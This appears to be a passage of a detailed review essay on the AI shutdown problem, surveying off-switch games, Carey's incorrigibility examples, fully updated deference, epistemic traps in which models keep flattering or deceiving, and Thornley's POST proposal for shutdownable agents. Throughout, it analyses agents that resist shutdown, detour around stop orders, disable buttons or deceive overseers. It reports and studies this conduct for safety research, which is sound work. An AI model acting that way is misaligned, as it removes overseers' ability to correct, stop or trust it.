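One of Neth's two objections to the off-switch result is that the agent may not be certain to learn our actual preferences. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, so it is 90% sure that she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 if her answer is always correct. But her answer could be garbled by a noisy channel, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. If the answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better by not asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. However small ε is, Rob will not ask if it is confident enough that Alice would like the hotel.

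Designers might try to make the agent ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Neth doubts this would work, because an agent needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

Perhaps an agent shouldn't always defer to someone who may be mistaken. According to *The Veto Variable*, Milli and colleagues showed that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent acting on their inferred preferences can do better than one that follows their literal instructions. Neth accepts that ignoring Alice can be reasonable if Rob's prior beliefs about her preferences are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers would not have to write down human preferences correctly, since the agent would ask. If the human's answers can mislead the agent, whether it asks depends on its prior, which is presumably as hard to get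 right as the preferences themselves.

I think this is the more serious of the two objections, because the agent can't tell from its own beliefs whether its confidence is justified. In the table above, the agent calculates correctly from its beliefs and still makes the wrong choice. Neth adds that a single failure could be enough to cause lasting harm if the action can't be undone, as in Russell's example of a climate plan that turns the sky orange.

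### Whether the agent trusts itself to learn

Neth's other objection is that the agent may not value learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a later decision worse on average. Pettigrew (2024) sets out the theorem's conditions in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. The evidence must be true, exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence must be true in any given situation, and the agent must plan to conditionalize, which means adopting the probabilities it previously assigned on the assumption of that evidence. Even then, true evidence can mislead in a particular case. Someone who learns that the weather is either sunny or windy might go out, find it windy, and wish they had stayed in.

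Some agents would not value information in this way. Neth's examples include agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes and agents that use ranges of probabilities instead of precise ones. An ordinary expected-utility maximiser can also refuse free information if it predicts that it might not conditionalize on it.

Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, shows that Good's theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will conditionalize, not that it actually will. In one example, Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and she may watch the first toss for free. If she watches and updates correctly, she will think the second toss has a two-thirds chance of matching the first. She will then choose a mild bet that wins or loses 1, with an expected value of 1/3. But she may overreact and become 90% confident, in which case she will choose a bet that wins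 2 or loses 10. By her present probabilities, that bet is worth −2. If ε is the probability that she overreacts, watching is worth

(1 − ε)/3 − 2ε,

which is negative when ε exceeds 1/7. Ann should then look away, since deciding without watching is worth 0.

Neth also proves that any doubt about conditionalizing makes free information harmful in some possible choice, and that such doubt never increases the value of information. Both results assume that the agent's updating errors are unrelated to which action is really best. Neth thinks advanced agents should have some doubt, because exact conditionalizing is computationally intractable in general and a physical system can malfunction.

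An agent can therefore have less reason to ask the human if it accurately predicts that it will update incorrectly on the answer. An agent that is wrongly certain it will update correctly still asks, and may then misinterpret the answer.

Whether this affects shutdown depends on what happens after the human answers. In the original game, pressing the off switch takes effect automatically, so the robot doesn't have to interpret the answer. It needs to predict how reliable the human is, but not how well it will itself update. Ahmed and Salow argue more generally in *Don't Look Now* that the right advice is to "make your act depend on the answer to a question", and that gathering information first is rational only when it does this. A binding off switch makes the robot's act depend directly on the human's answer.

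If the answer is not binding, the agent has no reason to avoid hearing it, because it can ignore it. With a 2% chance of a misleading answer, Rob would book the hotel even after Alice said no, because the booking would still have an expected value of about 2.8. If the answer is binding, Rob has a reason to book before Alice can answer. A binding switch removes the dependence on the agent's prediction of its own behavior, but an agent that distrusts the human still has a motive to bypass the switch.

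### Different kinds of human error

The calculation with q assumed that the human errs equally often whatever the stakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make fewer mistakes when more depends on the decision. Their human allows an action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 5, the human errs 12% of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but only 4.7% of the time when it is worth +15 or −15. An agent that is 95% sure the action is good would override this human in the first case and defer in the second. If it thought that the human had a fixed error rate of 12%, it would override in both.

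When the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction).

π′ is how quickly the chance of approval rises with U, and a correction is any case where the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is what the robot gains because corrections tend to be right, and the second is what it would expect to lose if they were random. Greater uncertainty therefore favours waiting, while a strong expectation that the action is good or bad makes waiting less worthwhile.

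People can also be unreliable when the stakes are high. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, since the toddler could hardly understand a fault in the car's driving. An adult who cannot follow what a complex agent is doing may be in a similar position. An agent that assumes people judge important matters well would then defer too readily.

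Wängberg and colleagues model an irrational human as someone who, with some probability, tries to minimise their own utility. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) find this unnatural and object that the robot in that model never learns what the human prefers. In their game, the human first sends the robot a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot estimates the human's utility from these choices, then uses a new recipe, keeps the old one or lets the human decide.

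If the human is rational, deferring is never worse than the alternatives. If the human's choices contain random noise and the robot is certain of the human's utility, the robot never defers. If the robot is uncertain, whether it defers depends on the specific probabilities and utilities. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible human, but not sufficient.

Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility never deferred. Its method discarded all information about how wrong that estimate might be, though 30 noisy choices leave plenty of room for error. Three other robots, which used different approximations to the full range of plausible utilities, did defer and made similar decisions, so even a rough measure of uncertainty was much better than none.

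The result changes in a second version, where the human cannot distinguish two options whose utilities differ by less than some limit but otherwise chooses correctly. A robot that knows the human's utility then has a reason to override only in these close cases. The human also has no incentive to lie, because the robot is trying to maximise the human's payoff. This would remove strategic deception, one of Neth's sources of misleading answers, but not honest mistakes. But if asking lowers utility at all, a robot with no uncertainty never asks, even when the human is perfectly rational. These results assume that the human and the robot share a prior and know that they do, which the paper concedes is unlikely in practice.

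The way people give feedback can make them look unreliable. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider people who must choose between options they find incomparable. This is common in the training of language models, where raters must say which of two answers is better. A rater with no real preference may choose one answer today and the other tomorrow. An agent that assumes a preference always exists will treat the reversal as an error and have less reason to defer to that rater. Letting raters say that they cannot choose would avoid this mistake.

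### When the agent knows something the human does not

Everything so far assumes that the human knows the value of the action, even if they sometimes choose badly. Garber, Subramani and colleagues drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and show that deference can fail even when the human and the agent are both rational, want the same thing and have no false beliefs.

In their main example, a human wants an agent to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The agent writes code that is equally likely to be of a legacy type, made for version 1.0, or a modern type, made for version 2.0. Only the agent knows the type. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

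| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from being asked. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so the human refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so the human approves. The expected payoff is 1. The agent does better by running legacy code without asking and asking about modern code, which the human approves only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best the two can achieve without talking, and it requires the agent to bypass the human half the time.

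The agent defers again if it has no useful information that the human lacks, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. Here it would only need to say "legacy" or "modern". The human could then approve exactly the two good combinations, for a payoff of 2, and the agent could always ask.

Partly improving the human's information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the agent always asks if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but under the best policy the agent runs one type of code without asking. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the agent less information, or a limited way to send messages, can also reduce deference.

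A related limitation of the original game is that the human is the agent's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source might disable its switch, use that source and then decide for itself. An agent that expects to learn nothing more from the human no longer has the human's knowledge as a reason to defer, which is especially dangerous if its model of human preferences doesn't include the true ones.

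In the file example, the agent maximises the human's expected payoff by bypassing the human. Garber and colleagues argue that this may still not be what people want, because a payoff function may not capture everything they care about. Someone who also values keeping control might accept a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4 in return for an agent that always asks. But the agent will make that trade only if the utility it maximises includes the value of control, or if something other than expected utility makes it ask.

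## Deference when the agent's model leaves out the truth

An agent that learns what people want can learn only what its model allows for. If the model leaves out their real preferences, the agent misinterprets their orders, and further orders do not help. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, by Ryan Carey, examines how this affects the off-switch argument. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. Carey built a series of small games in which the agent's reward function has a 10% chance of containing a sign error.

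### A sign error

In every game, the human knows a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent does not. The agent can take a safe option worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human recommends an option, and the agent treats the recommendation as evidence about θ, assuming that the human errs less than 1% of the time.

An agent with the correct reward function follows the recommendation. A faulty agent has 2 + 52θ in place of 2 − 52θ. It expects the risky option to bring either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the human recommends. In 5% of games the agent is faulty and θ is 1. The human then loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since the human never gains more than 2 in the other games, the average is negative under every human policy. Even with the best recommendations it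 is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05. With the same payoffs, even a 6% chance of a sign error would make the average negative.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the agent has started the risky option but before it does any damage. The faulty agent ignores the order, so the human still loses on average. Under the agent's reward function, stopping is wrong whatever θ is, so the agent can explain the order only as one of the human's rare mistakes, which give no information about θ.

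Hard-coding the agent to obey stop orders fixes this. The human can always recommend the safe option and order a stop if the agent sets out on the risky one. A correct agent then yields 1 and a faulty one yields 0, for an average of 0.9.

This works until the agent finds a route to the risky payoff that bypasses the point where stop orders take effect. The faulty agent does not expect the human to stop it on purpose, but it knows there is a chance, below 1%, that the human will stop it by mistake. Avoiding that chance has no downside for the agent, so it takes the detour, and the human again loses 50 in 5% of games.

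Designers could give the agent a large reward for stopping, but then a correct agent would stop too, and the human would get nothing. Carey also tries a simple form of utility indifference, in which the agent's reward for stopping equals what it expects to get by continuing from the button. Suppose the faulty agent expects a reward of V if it goes to the button, whether or not the human stops it. If the detour lowers its expected reward to V − 0.01, the agent goes to the button and obeys the stop order, and the human again gets 0.9 on average. If the detour raises its expected reward to V + 0.01, the agent takes it and the human loses on average. Such a gain is realistic because the agent might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources.

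A stricter form of indifference would give the agent as much reward as it could have received by avoiding shutdown altogether. The agent would then often have several equally good actions, and nothing would determine which one it takes. Requiring it to break ties in the human's favour would make it defer wherever it could be stopped, which would defeat the purpose of letting it make decisions.

### Why the earlier theorems do not apply

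In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove the theorem that comes closest to ruling out these losses. It concerns a robot that updates its beliefs about a person's preferences after every order and then takes the action with the highest expected reward. On average, this robot does at least as well as one that follows every order, and it does better if the person sometimes gives bad orders.

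In the proof, following the order is one of the robot's options, and the robot chooses the option with the highest average value, so following the order cannot have a higher average value than the robot's choice. But the robot calculates these averages from its updated beliefs, known as its posterior. The calculated averages match the real ones only if the posterior is correct, which requires a correct initial model of the person. Carey's faulty agent follows the same procedure and calculates 54 where the true value is −50. The off-switch theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues depends on the same condition.

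Carey argues that to meet this condition in practice, an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Designers could only approximate this, and their approximations would have to be free of bugs and let the agent learn the right things in every future situation where its values might be wrong. But a shutdown button is supposed to work when safeguards like these have failed.

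Carey would therefore rely on a small shutdown module with verified code that can override the agent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work, likewise argues in its announcement, *New paper*, that agents with learned utility functions still need additional lines of defence. The shutdown module needs far fewer parts to be right, but Carey also requires that the agent have no incentive to remove or ignore it, even when the rest of the system is wrong. The detour shows how hard this is, because the stop rule worked perfectly and the agent still avoided it due to an error elsewhere. Carey thinks a suitable design is feasible but does not give one.

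### Testing for missing features

An agent's model can exclude the truth in ways other than sign errors. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a person orders a robot to take one of ten actions in each round. Each action has ten features, which the person weights according to their preferences. The robot estimates these weights from the orders and decides whether to obey. With the right model, it gradually learns to follow only the best orders and earns more reward than a robot that always obeys.

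A robot whose model lacks some of the features obeys less than it should, and can do worse than one that always obeys. Suppose the robot knows about only one feature. Whatever weight it gives that feature, the best action must be the one with the most of it or the one with the least. The robot can therefore make sense of orders for only two of the ten actions, and it treats the rest as mistakes. A robot whose model includes irrelevant extra features obeys more than it would with the right model, but it still earns more than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should risk including too many features rather than too few.

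The robot can also be wrong about how often people make mistakes. This does no harm if it uses the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the observed orders most probable. Assuming noisier orders multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the ranking of actions stays the same. For the theoretically optimal robot, the error can change the ranking, because that robot also has prior beliefs about the weights and the assumed noise determines how far orders can shift those beliefs.

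Other mistakes about people can matter much more. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In its experiments with several human biases, more accurate models consistently led to more accurate rewards, so the worst case may be uncommon.

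Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. The robot obeys every order during an initial burn-in period. For each order, it finds the weights that best explain that order alone and checks whether a person with those weights would have given the order. If too many orders fail this check, the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate. This is a form of policy mixing, which combines an obedient policy with an independent one. With a burn-in of ten orders, the robot did better than one without the check when features were missing and equally well when none were.

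The test should catch the sign error in Carey's games if the human recommends the safe option during the burn-in, since no value of θ would explain that recommendation. But Carey also describes an error that the test misses. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the agent's model treats the two as one action, and the agent always performs the worse version. Every order matches the agent's prediction, so the agent passes the test and keeps doing the worse one. If the better action is to shut down, the agent will ignore stop orders permanently.

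The test can therefore find orders that the agent cannot explain, but not orders that it misperceives. It also covers only what happens during the burn-in, which may include few stop orders or none. Operators could add drills, and they would need to check from outside that the agent had stopped.

### Staying on to learn more

Even an agent with a sound model may resist shutdown if it can learn something by staying on. The off-switch game excludes this possibility because it lasts only one round. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with relaxing both the one-round assumption and the assumption that asking the human carries no penalty.

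Suppose the game has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 to the human and the other worth 1. The agent proposes the first, and the human orders it to shut down. The agent correctly concludes that this action is bad. In a single round it would have no reason to stay on, but now it has 99 rounds left in which another action might be worthwhile. Instead of shutting down, it does nothing and later proposes the second action. Freedman and Gleave restore deference by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut down". The agent can then infer from a shutdown order that no other action is worth trying, provided it believes that the human has considered the alternatives.

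Human mistakes also matter more over many rounds because long plans are harder to judge. An agent that expects more mistakes about longer plans has more reason to override the human's answers. It can ask about one small step at a time, but then it has to ask much more often, and each question takes up the human's time. In the earlier hotel example, asking Alice raised the expected value from 10 to 18. If answering took up time worth more than 8 to her, Rob would do better to book without asking.

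Freedman and Gleave found that these failures were mostly mild. Their agents usually paused or looked for more information instead of carrying out a rejected plan. This restraint depends on the agent accepting the rejection as evidence. Carey's faulty agent does not, so it carries out the plan anyway.

### When the agent has nothing left to learn

An agent that stays on to learn may eventually find that further evidence is not worth gathering. From then on, people's orders give it no reason to defer. Researchers at MIRI call this the problem of fully updated deference.

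Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an agent that is sure people want the world filled with office supplies. It considers blue paperclips, red paperclips and yellow staples equally likely, and starts making blue paperclips. When people rush to switch it off, it rules out blue paperclips. If the right product is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, guessing between the other two is worth 0.5. Letting people switch it off is better than guessing if, by the agent's standard, what they do next is worth at least, say, 0.6. But the agent can also stay on, find out which product they want, and make it, which is worth nearly 1. An agent that expects to learn the answer later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now.

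People in this example want neither product. As the agent learns which colour they like best, it becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth.

Stuart Russell objected that the agent could be this certain of something so wrong only if its prior gave zero probability to everything else people might want. He also pointed out that staying on to observe is itself an action and could do harm, for example if the agent is blocking a railway line. Unless the agent is certain that staying on is harmless, it has a reason to ask about that too. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on something far from human values. He added that even a perfect rule would produce an agent that never needed correction, which is different from one that accepts it. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement seems to depend on whether the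 agent's model of human utility could be wrong in a way that nobody can correct.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent already knows everything the human has observed about the situation, there is an optimal policy in which it never waits for the human, because it would learn nothing new from an order. The proof assumes that the agent and the human have the same payoffs and that both know the structure of the game. Without these assumptions, knowing all the facts is not enough to make deference unnecessary. Carey's faulty agent, for example, could learn θ exactly and still reduce the human's payoff by 50.

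The reply therefore holds only if the agent's final estimate of what people want is accurate enough for its decisions to turn out better than theirs. In Russell's version, people would be fine if the agent settled on a slightly wrong utility function, so long as pursuing it gave them at least 99.9% of what the right one would. He is right to measure the error by its results, because a small error in the function can have large effects. In Carey's games, the wrong function differs from the right one by a single sign. But the agent cannot measure the error this way, because it judges results by its own function. People would have to do it, and a fully updated agent has no reason to act on what they find.

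*The Veto Variable* distinguishes certainty about a goal from certainty about one's competence in pursuing it. An agent that is sure what people want may still value their ability to override it if it expects to make mistakes carrying out its plans. How much it values that ability depends on how well it predicts those mistakes.

### Data that keep confirming a mistake

An agent with a wrong model may never notice the error, because its actions partly determine what it observes, and those observations may fit the wrong model well. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe a stable state in which the agent does what is best given its belief, and that belief fits the resulting data at least as well as any other it considers possible. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which the log probability of the data is lower under the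 model than under the truth.

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, apply this idea to AI systems that learn from human approval. Their agent can either flatter a user or be honest. Flattery really wins approval with probability p_S and honesty with probability p_H. The agent's model has only one adjustable number, t. It assumes that flattery wins approval with probability t and honesty with probability 1 − t, so it cannot represent a world where people usually approve of both. If the agent flatters a share s of the time, the value of t that best fits its data is

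t = s · p_S + (1 − s) · (1 − p_H).

The agent flatters if t is above 0.5.

Suppose p_S is 0.6 and p_H is 0.9, so honesty is better. An agent that always flatters sees 60% approval and sets t to 0.6. This predicts approval of flattery correctly, but it also predicts that honesty would win approval only 40% of the time. The agent therefore keeps flattering and never finds out that the real figure is 90%. An agent that starts out honest sets t to 0.1 and stays honest. Occasional honesty would not change the first agent's behavior, since t stays above 0.5 as long as it flatters more than 80% of the time. An agent that could estimate the two probabilities separately would learn from trying both that honesty was better.

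If people usually disapprove of both flattery and honesty, the agent never settles on either. When the probability of approval is 0.2 for flattery (p_S) and 0.4 for honesty (p_H), flattering makes honesty look better to the agent, and being honest then makes flattery look better. Making honesty more rewarding than flattery is therefore not enough to keep this agent honest. Xu and colleagues prove that only honesty can persist if p_H is above 0.5 and p_S is below 0.5.

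In their second model, the agent can either act honestly and score 10, or deceive people and score 100 if it succeeds and −100 if they catch it. Deception has the higher average score if the risk of being caught is below (100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45. Suppose the real risk is 0.9, but the agent considers only risks of up to 0.1. Each time people catch it, its estimate moves towards 0.1 but cannot go higher. Even at 0.1, the agent expects deception to score 80 on average, when the true average is −80, so it goes on deceiving however often people catch it. An agent deciding whether to ignore stop orders could get stuck in the same way if it considers only low probabilities that ignoring them does harm.

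An agent that considers a wider range of values for the risk of deception, from 0.1 to 0.6, can remain honest. But while it is honest, it gets no evidence about that risk, so nothing corrects it if it becomes too optimistic. Once it tries deception, it learns that the risk is high and has a reason to stop. If one attempt to ignore a stop order can do irreversible damage, the agent learns this too late to prevent it.

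Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Each model made 50 choices in a row and could see its last ten results. In the flattery game, the models were reliably honest only where the theory predicted it, and they switched back and forth most when both kinds of answer usually met with disapproval. In the deception game, prompts gave the models an optimistic, pessimistic or mixed view of the risk. Models given the optimistic prompt deceived people almost every time, even as the real risk approached certainty, while those given the pessimistic prompt almost never did, even when there was no risk. The deception results are weaker evidence for the theory than they look, because a model that followed its prompt and ignored its results would have behaved the same way.

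Xu and colleagues therefore recommend designing agents that cannot believe unsafe actions are low-risk. In their example, an agent that never puts the risk of being caught below 0.5 will not deceive anyone, because deception is worthwhile only when that risk is below 0.45. But if the reward for successful deception were 1,000 instead of 100, this threshold would rise to 0.9, and the same agent could deceive people. So a pessimistic model protects people only up to a certain level of reward for deception, which designers would have to predict.

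An agent could instead doubt all its models. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies decision makers who use a set of models but fear that the truth lies outside it. For each model, they also consider alternatives. They add a penalty to an action's value under each alternative, with larger penalties for alternatives further from the model, and judge the action by the lowest total. Suppose Carey's faulty agent expects 54 from continuing but also considers an alternative in which it would get −50. If the penalty is 30, continuing counts as −20 and the agent prefers to stop, which is worth 0. If the penalty is 60, continuing counts as 10 and it carries on. The size of the penalty determines whether the agent obeys, and designers would have to set it without knowing how wrong the model is. Such doubt also wouldn't help the agent that treats shutting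 down and continuing as the same action, because it can't represent the difference between them.

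## Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

An agent that compares continuing to run with stopping can get the comparison wrong. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between a short run and a long one. His proposal grew out of a theorem about agents that do have such preferences.

### Thornley's first theorem

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. The agent estimates that trying to prevent a press makes one less likely and that trying to cause a press makes one more likely. The choice affects nothing else. The agent stops at once if someone presses the button and otherwise carries on.

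The theorem concerns what the agent predicts for each case. If it prefers its predicted future without a press to its predicted future with one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one. The proof has six premises, in which a lottery is a set of possible futures with a probability for each:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
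- Backward Induction: the agent predicts which lottery it would choose, or get without choosing, at the next step after each action and in each state that might follow. It uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent does not mind having tried to manipulate the button, only what comes of it.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between two lotteries the agent is indifferent between makes no difference to it.
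- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: if the agent prefers X to Y, it prefers a higher chance of X and a lower chance of Y.

Backward Induction, the premise about self-prediction, requires the agent to make predictions and act on them, but the predictions need not come true. All the probabilities in the theorem are also the agent's own beliefs.

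Suppose an agent cataloguing a library's old index cards values each correct entry at 1 and each corrupted one at −1. It expects to add 100 correct entries if it keeps running, but because of a fault it would corrupt 50 instead. The shutdown button has a 0.9 chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone and a 0.1 chance if the agent interferes. By the agent's forecast, interfering is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 and leaving the button alone is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10. The true values are −45 and −5. The agent therefore resists shutdown, even though shutting down would have been better by its own standard.

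A false self-prediction can have the same effect. The agent might know about the fault and predict that it will repair the fault before continuing, even though it will prioritize speed when it later calculates what to do. The theorem still applies because it depends on the choice the agent predicts. Removing Backward Induction is not a promising solution because, as Thornley points out, an agent without it would not think even one step ahead and could hardly be useful.

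Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the shutdown request. A dog may prefer to eat what it finds in the street and still drop it when told to. A request is also evidence that continuing would do harm, so it can change the agent's forecast. Suppose the cataloguing agent gives the fault a 5% probability. A request that is 20 times as likely with the fault as without it raises this to 51%, and the agent still expects about +23 from continuing. If the request is 50 times as likely, the probability rises to 72% and the agent expects about −9, so it prefers to stop. Whether it stops therefore depends on how informative it thinks people's requests are, as in the off-switch game. An agent whose model leaves out the fault would not change its forecast.

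### No preference between lengths

If an agent's preferences are complete, then for any two lotteries it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley's second theorem shows why a designer can't rely on such an agent to stay indifferent between stopping early and stopping late, since any improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run, it can lack a preference in at most 6. A third theorem shows that an agent patient enough to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to influence a later press of the shutdown button, with more patient agents giving up more.

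*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is one complete run of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. A POST agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley says an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. For example, someone has incomplete preferences if they choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always choose mint with chips over plain mint.

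An agent that chose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it would be unsafe. But Thornley argues that agents in the wider world never choose between definite lengths, because they might stop early or late whatever they do, and their actions only change the chances. For such choices, Thornley derives a rule called Neutrality, which says that the agent never sacrifices anything to shift probability from one length to another. The key premise is that the agent behaves like a customer who won't bribe a shopkeeper to bias a prize wheel because they have no preference among its flavours.

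A stronger rule, Neutrality+, also covers choices where one action is better at some lengths and worse at others. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l).

Here l runs over the possible lengths, and u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given that the agent runs for l steps. This is ordinary expected utility with the probabilities of the lengths left out. During training, designers can set how much each length counts, so the agent acts as if shutdown at each step had a fixed probability that the agent could not influence.

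Such an agent can still invest. In one of Thornley's examples, it can earn $1 immediately, or earn nothing at first and $3 at the second step if it is still running. The first option leaves it with $1 whether it runs for one step or two, and these totals sum to $2. The second leaves it with $0 after one step or $3 after two, which sum to $3, so the agent invests.

### Which forecasts drop out

The agent's choice doesn't depend on its forecasts of when people will shut it down or how far its actions would change that time, so even large errors in those forecasts don't affect what it does. Its choice still depends on its forecasts of what it will achieve for each length of time it might run, what it will lose by resisting shutdown, and which lengths are possible at all.

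Suppose the cataloguing agent now works correctly, at 100 cards a day, and will run for one day or two. Disabling its button would take the time needed for two cards. It would also reduce the chance of a shutdown after the first day from 0.9 to 0.1. An ordinary maximiser would expect 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110 cards if it leaves the button alone and 0.1 × 98 + 0.9 × 198 = 188 if it disables it, so it would disable it. A neutral agent compares the totals at each length instead:

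| | Cards if it runs one day | Cards if it runs two days | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Disable it (true values) | 98 | 198 | 296 |
| Disable it (with a false forecast) | 101 | 204 | 305 |

With correct forecasts, the agent leaves the button alone, because disabling it would mean cataloguing two fewer cards at either run length. In the last row, the agent wrongly believes that the program listening for the button slows it down and that removing the program would let it catalogue three more cards a day, so it disables the button. An imagined gain of just over 1.3 cards a day would have been enough. The agent still has no preference for a longer run and would remove any other program for the same reason.

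Designers can enlarge this margin by making resistance less attractive to the agent. Thornley suggests, among other things, training agents to dislike resisting and promising to frustrate their interests if people catch them resisting. If the library promised to delete 20 cards for any tampering, and the agent was certain the library would do so, the imagined gain would have to exceed about 14.7 cards a day. But the threat would make no difference if the agent expected nobody to notice.

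The agent's forecast of which lengths are possible matters because Neutrality applies only if both options give some probability to the same lengths. Suppose the agent is certain that disabling the button would rule out a shutdown after one day. The two options then cover different lengths, so a POST agent has no preference between them and may disable the button at random, even if doing so uses up resources. Thornley replies that competent agents do not assign zero probability to such possibilities, since they could never revise that estimate and would accept absurd bets on it. This is a good reason not to build agents that way, but a program that rounds very small probabilities down to zero would have the same problem.

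An agent may also resist shutdown when it treats the fact that it is still running as evidence of its own power. In Thornley's example, an agent that allows shutdown makes 1 paperclip at the first step and, if it is still running, 2 more at the second. If it resists, it makes none at the first step, but if it is still running at the second, it concludes that it is probably more powerful and expects to make 10. Allowing shutdown therefore yields more paperclips if the agent runs for one step (1 versus 0), while resisting yields more if it runs for two (10 versus 3). Neutrality no longer settles the choice, and if the agent adds up the paperclips from both run lengths with equal weight, Neutrality+ requires it to resist, because resisting totals 10 and allowing shutdown totals 4.

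Thornley expects such cases to cause little trouble. Surviving after very little resistance would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would prefer to resist only slightly, which in Thornley's example raises its chance of a second step from 10% to 10.01%. The effect also fades as the agent becomes sure of its own abilities. This second point holds up well when forecasts are wrong, because an agent that is sure of a false estimate of its power also learns nothing from surviving.

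A neutral agent can cause trouble even when its forecasts are correct. Like the compensated agent that tied its button to a coin toss, it can gain by arranging to be shut down early after bad news, because longer runs then tend to follow good news.

### Blocking the button by accident

Thornley also considers an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its only shutdown button. No other plan would produce more paperclips, however long the agent runs, so Neutrality gives it no reason to build elsewhere. Thornley regards this as accidental resistance, since the agent would leave the button alone if the button were somewhere else.

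Telling the agent about the button would not help. Moving the factory would mean fewer paperclips however long the agent runs, and its only other effect would be to raise the chance of an early shutdown, which the rule ignores. A neutral agent therefore blocks the button whether or not it foresees doing so. It would also not spend resources to repair a broken button, just as the compensated agent would not spend them on a feature that halts its machinery.

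Thornley's remedy is to provide several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance. This works if the mechanisms are independent, but three buttons that send their signals through one relay, like the one in the network example, can all fail at once. The operators have to look for such a weakness themselves because the agent has no reason to look for it.

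### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a training method for POST. Their agents collect coins in small grids. By default an agent stops after a set number of moves, but stepping on a certain tile delays the shutdown. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row and cannot remember which lengths it chose before. For a coin of value c in the i-th run, its reward is

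λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

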